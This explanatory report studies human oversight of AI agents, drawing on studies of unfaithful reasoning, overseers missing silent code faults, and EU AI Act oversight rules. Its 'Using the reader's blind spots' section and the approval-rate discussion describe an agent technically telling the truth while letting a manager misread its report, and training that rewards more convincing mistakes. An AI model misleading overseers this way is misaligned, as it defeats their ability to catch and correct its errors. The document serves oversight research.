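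To test faithfulness, they added a hint to each question, such as the user's guess at the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. The original Qwen3-14B mentioned it 66% of the time, even though another model had rated its reasoning as very readable. The fully trained version mentioned it 68% of the time. Rewarding the model directly for mentioning hints raised the figure to 78%, but the model then did worse on two other measures of faithfulness.

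Even when a model's reasoning is readable, people can't easily tell which sentences influenced later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed sentences from models' reasoning one at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it. They then asked 80 people to pick the influential sentence from four options. People were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

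In one example, the later sentence gives the length of a sprint as 60 metres. The correct choice is the earlier remark "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", although the sentence that states the distance is the more obvious one. Removing the remark made the model start planning what to calculate instead of stating the length. Such a change may affect only the order of the steps, so the low score doesn't mean that people misunderstood the maths. They could probably have checked the solution easily, even though they couldn't tell which sentences had shaped it.

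## Do explanations help non-experts oversee AI systems?

Many people who must judge, approve or correct an AI system's work don't know its field well, so they depend on what the system reports about that work. In experiments, people have often approved faulty work with confidence, and extra arguments or guidance from a model haven't made their judgements more accurate overall. Seeing arguments for both sides did seem to help when the model was wrong. A system that could predict what its reader will miss could explain its work better, but it could also use that ability to win approval for bad work.

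### What an overseer needs from an explanation

Suppose the clinic chain resumes its move to the new booking software and gives the job to an AI agent. The agent reports to the manager:

> Migration complete. All 4,212 appointments match the backup.

The manager has to understand what the agent is claiming, know what evidence would refute it, and notice if nobody has looked for that evidence. The agent claims that every appointment is now in the new software, which a single missing appointment would refute. But the manager's team calls the paper diary "the backup", while the agent uses the term for a saved copy of the old booking data, so the manager wrongly believes that the agent has compared the new software with the diary. Nobody has checked the appointments that receptionists have written in the diary since the trial at Leeds.

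The manager may still feel well informed, because the report is short, precise and free of strange words. That feeling says little about whether the work is sound. A better guide is how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true:

strength of evidence = P(evidence | claim is true) / P(evidence | claim is false)

A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help. If the danger is that diary entries are missing, the agent would report 4,212 matches either way, so the ratio is 1.

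### Faults that pass the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people overseeing a coding agent. In each of six tasks, the agent wrote a short Python function. Two were correct, two had faults that automatic checks caught, and two had faults that the checks missed. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

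The study required basic Python, so none of the participants was a complete layperson. Six rated themselves as beginners, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a result, or 39%. The rate was 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. People who can't program at all would presumably do worse.

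Success also varied by task, from 8% for the hardest fault to 75% for the easiest. In the easiest task, a function meant to add up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code might not have exposed the fault.

People's confidence barely reflected whether they had found the fault. On a five-point scale, it averaged 4.30 for fixed faults and 4.12 for missed ones in the first three tasks, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the last three. For 34 of the 43 missed faults, people rated their confidence at 4 or 5. After the first three tasks, they learned how their solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of silent faults, up from 28%, but their confidence didn't become a better indicator of whether they had fixed a fault.

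Passing the checks was weak evidence that a function was correct here, because half of the functions that passed at first had silent faults. The participants didn't know this, and a real agent may make silent mistakes far less often. But the checks couldn't distinguish silent faults from correct code, however rare the faults were.

The table shows how people dealt with the 71 silent faults.

| Outcome | Faults |
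|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

Most people did check, but many of their checks couldn't have revealed the fault. Time spent and self-rated thoroughness were better indicators than confidence of whether people had caught it. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The 16 people who caught one silent fault and missed the other rated their checking as more thorough on the one they caught, by an average of 0.93 points. An organisation deciding whether to rely on an approval might therefore learn more by asking what the overseer tested than how sure they are.

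A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

### Judging answers in an unfamiliar field

Unlike the coding study, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help. It used questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, that most people couldn't answer from their own knowledge. Each question had two possible answers. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

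In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. They made a guess, then questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half first read two arguments by GPT-4, one for each answer. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after the conversation, but people would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's original answer. Those who had read the arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

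When the model was wrong, reading the arguments for both sides did seem to make people more accurate, although this result comes from an exploratory analysis. Many of the people who overcame a wrong answer had caught the model contradicting itself. That approach would fail against a model whose mistakes are consistent.

The second study gave people more time and access to the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For every question, they read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, then did about 20 minutes of research without AI. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Participants scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the listed questions would help a non-expert, so a better list might have worked.

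Researching GPT-4's answers made people more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. This happened even among participants who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues call the effect confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that finding support for any of the model's claims made people more confident in its conclusion.

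A simple formula shows why it is hard to improve on a model that is usually right. Let r be the share of its right answers that people reject and c the share of its wrong answers that they correct:

accuracy = 0.75 × (1 − r) + 0.25 × c

If people correct 20% of the wrong answers but also reject 8% of the right ones, their accuracy is 74%, slightly below the 75% they would get by accepting everything. To improve on the model, they have to correct wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they reject right ones. If the model were right 99% of the time, that ratio would have to be more than 99. Accuracy isn't always the right goal, however. If a missed error could harm a patient and a false alarm takes ten minutes, many false alarms may be worthwhile.

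Both studies used models from 2023. Current models are right more often, which makes it harder for an overseer to improve on their answers, and they may also write better guidance. The studies are therefore better evidence of how people respond to a usually reliable adviser than of how much explanations from current models could help.

Recchia and colleagues cite more encouraging research from 2023 and 2024, in which people judged answers more accurately after a debate between two advisers than after hearing from only one. But the single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so trusting it was a poor strategy. An adviser that argues for the answer it thinks is right is harder to improve on. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published study in which people judging a modern leading model had done better with a debate or similar method than with that kind of advice.

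In another study, from 2022, people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people did worse when they talked to the model for longer. People may have succeeded partly by answering the questions they already knew and trusting the model on the rest. This advantage would shrink as models learn more.

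### How a poor picture of the reader hides errors

Jiang and colleagues found that over half of the agents' reports they tested were unusable, mostly because the reports contained names that the requester had never seen. Such names can confuse an overseer and can also hide a fault. One participant in the coding study said, "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation", and accepted the code because the tests passed. People who don't understand part of a report may therefore approve it without asking what that part means.

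An unstated premise is harder to notice. The agent's report on the migration depends on the assumption that the saved copy contains every current appointment. If the manager knew about this assumption, they could reject it at once, because they know that receptionists have been using the diary. They could do this without understanding databases, as long as they knew what the agent had compared.

The agent may also leave out something that seems too obvious to mention, such as the fact that it can't read a paper diary. It can easily omit the limits of a test for the same reason. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some treated test results as a guarantee that code was correct. If even developers do this, a manager is unlikely to work out what "all appointments match" leaves untested.

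A more useful report would give the manager the missing information:

> The new software has all 4,212 appointments that were in the old system on 3 March. I haven't compared it with the paper diaries, so appointments written there since then may be missing.

This version is longer and less reassuring. It also gives the manager a way to test the claim, by looking for a few recent diary entries in the new software.

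### Using the reader's blind spots

Now suppose the agent can predict how the manager will understand "the backup". It can explain the term, or leave the sentence as it is and let the manager approve the work. Checking the original report for false statements wouldn't reveal the problem, because everything in it was true.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't show that the systems misled anyone or predicted what people would overlook. GPT-5 showed something closer to that ability in the tasks where it gave simulated characters false beliefs by arranging what they saw, but real overseers are less predictable.

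A single persuasive adviser can weaken oversight. In experiments from 2024 that Recchia and colleagues describe, judges agreed more often with stronger models. Since the models had to defend the wrong answer half the time, the judges became less accurate. The result shows that a capable model can mislead a judge when instructed to argue for a side, but not how often a model would try to do so without that instruction.

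Training could encourage this behaviour without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, which rewards answers that people approve of. If q is the share of a model's answers that are right, then:

approval rate = q × P(approve | right) + (1 − q) × P(approve | wrong)

A model that is right 80% of the time has an approval rate of 88% if people approve 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If its wrong answers became convincing enough for people to approve 90% of them, the rate would rise to 94%. To reach 94% by making fewer mistakes, the model would have to be right about 97% of the time. Training on approval alone rewards both changes equally, and making mistakes more convincing may be easier to learn than making fewer of them.

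People's preferences can make this worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them more than another person would. It also cites a study of real conversations with Claude in which users' beliefs, values or actions became less well aligned with reality, yet users rated those conversations favourably. If developers train on such ratings, careless oversight can shape the next model too. The reward has to depend on whether the reader reached a correct judgement, so trainers need to know the right answer in at least some cases. Making models worse at predicting what readers understand isn't the remedy, since good explanations need that ability.

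### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for high-risk systems, which include certain systems used in hiring and in medical devices. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that human overseers can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for problems and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to override or stop the system and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text.

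These rules don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Most high-risk systems already in use when the rules start will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030.

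Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An untrained layperson is therefore not meant to oversee a high-risk system alone under the Act. But neither article requires anyone to test whether an overseer has understood a particular output, and the coding study suggests that an overseer's own impression of having understood it is a poor substitute for a test.

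The clinic's booking software probably isn't high-risk. The manager would mainly benefit from the broader AI literacy duty, which already applies. Since the July amendment, organisations have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Better explanations, independent checks or less lay oversight

People disagree about how best to improve lay oversight. Some favour better explanations because people can often use the right evidence once they have it. In the coding study, people recognised the fault in 30 of the 35 cases where their own tests had produced evidence of it. In 34 of the 43 cases where a fault survived, they had never produced such evidence. An explanation that suggested a test that included a refund could have helped them produce it.

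This argument has two weaknesses. People who think of a good test themselves may also be better at interpreting its result. And an agent that overlooked refunds when it wrote the code may overlook them again when it suggests tests, much as GPT-4's research questions often missed what mattered. A list of the system's known weaknesses might help more, because it doesn't depend on the agent detecting its own mistake. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 exam answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred approaches such as learning where the system was weak and concentrating on borderline cases.

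Supporters of independent checking can point out that an overseer who has seen the system's answer is no longer neutral. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, another ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers. Ten people are too few to show that working without the answers produces better judges, and two others in the group scored only 50% and 58%.

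Even an average independent judge can be useful when combined with the model. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, the person is right 73% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. On a question with two possible answers:

P(they agree) = 0.75 × 0.73 + 0.25 × 0.27 = 0.615

P(right | they agree) = (0.75 × 0.73) / 0.615 = 0.89

When the model and the person agree, the answer is right 89% of the time, and their disagreements show where an expert should look. The benefit would be smaller in practice because their errors will often coincide, since a question that misleads the model may also mislead the person. The method also requires someone to do the work twice.

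A blinded copy of the model can do a check that takes less effort. It receives the agent's report and the manager's background, including what the team means by "the backup", and has to identify what the agent compared. If it answers "the paper diary", the report needs rewriting. This tests whether the manager would understand the report, but not whether the work is correct. A second model could look for errors in the work itself, but Recchia and colleagues cite research in which models often failed to refute subtly wrong programs, even when they could write correct ones. A plausible argument that misleads people might also mislead another model.

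The argument for relying less on lay oversight is that it protects nobody if the overseers don't understand what they are responsible for. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means to do so. Beginners in the coding study missed five out of six silent faults, and even advanced programmers missed more than two in five. Mitchell and colleagues add that long use of automation weakens the skills and attention that oversight needs. They argue that developers should give overseers' needs the same priority as the agent's abilities, for example by adding pauses that make people think before approving something.

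Other safeguards depend less on whether one person notices a fault. Gaube and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight, in which some people watch individual outputs, others look for patterns over days or weeks, and others enforce the rules. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also did some oversight before the agent started, by restricting it and planning the work with it. The clinic could let the agent copy appointments but not delete them, keep the old system available for a month, and pay a database specialist to check the result.

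But the specialist might not know about the diary. The reanalysis of the 2022 study suggests that people contribute most when they have information the model lacks, and the manager knows how the clinics have been running since the trial at Leeds. Asking the manager to approve a database migration makes poor use of that knowledge. The agent could instead ask where else staff have recorded appointments since 3 March. The manager can answer without technical knowledge, and the answer would reveal the missing entries.
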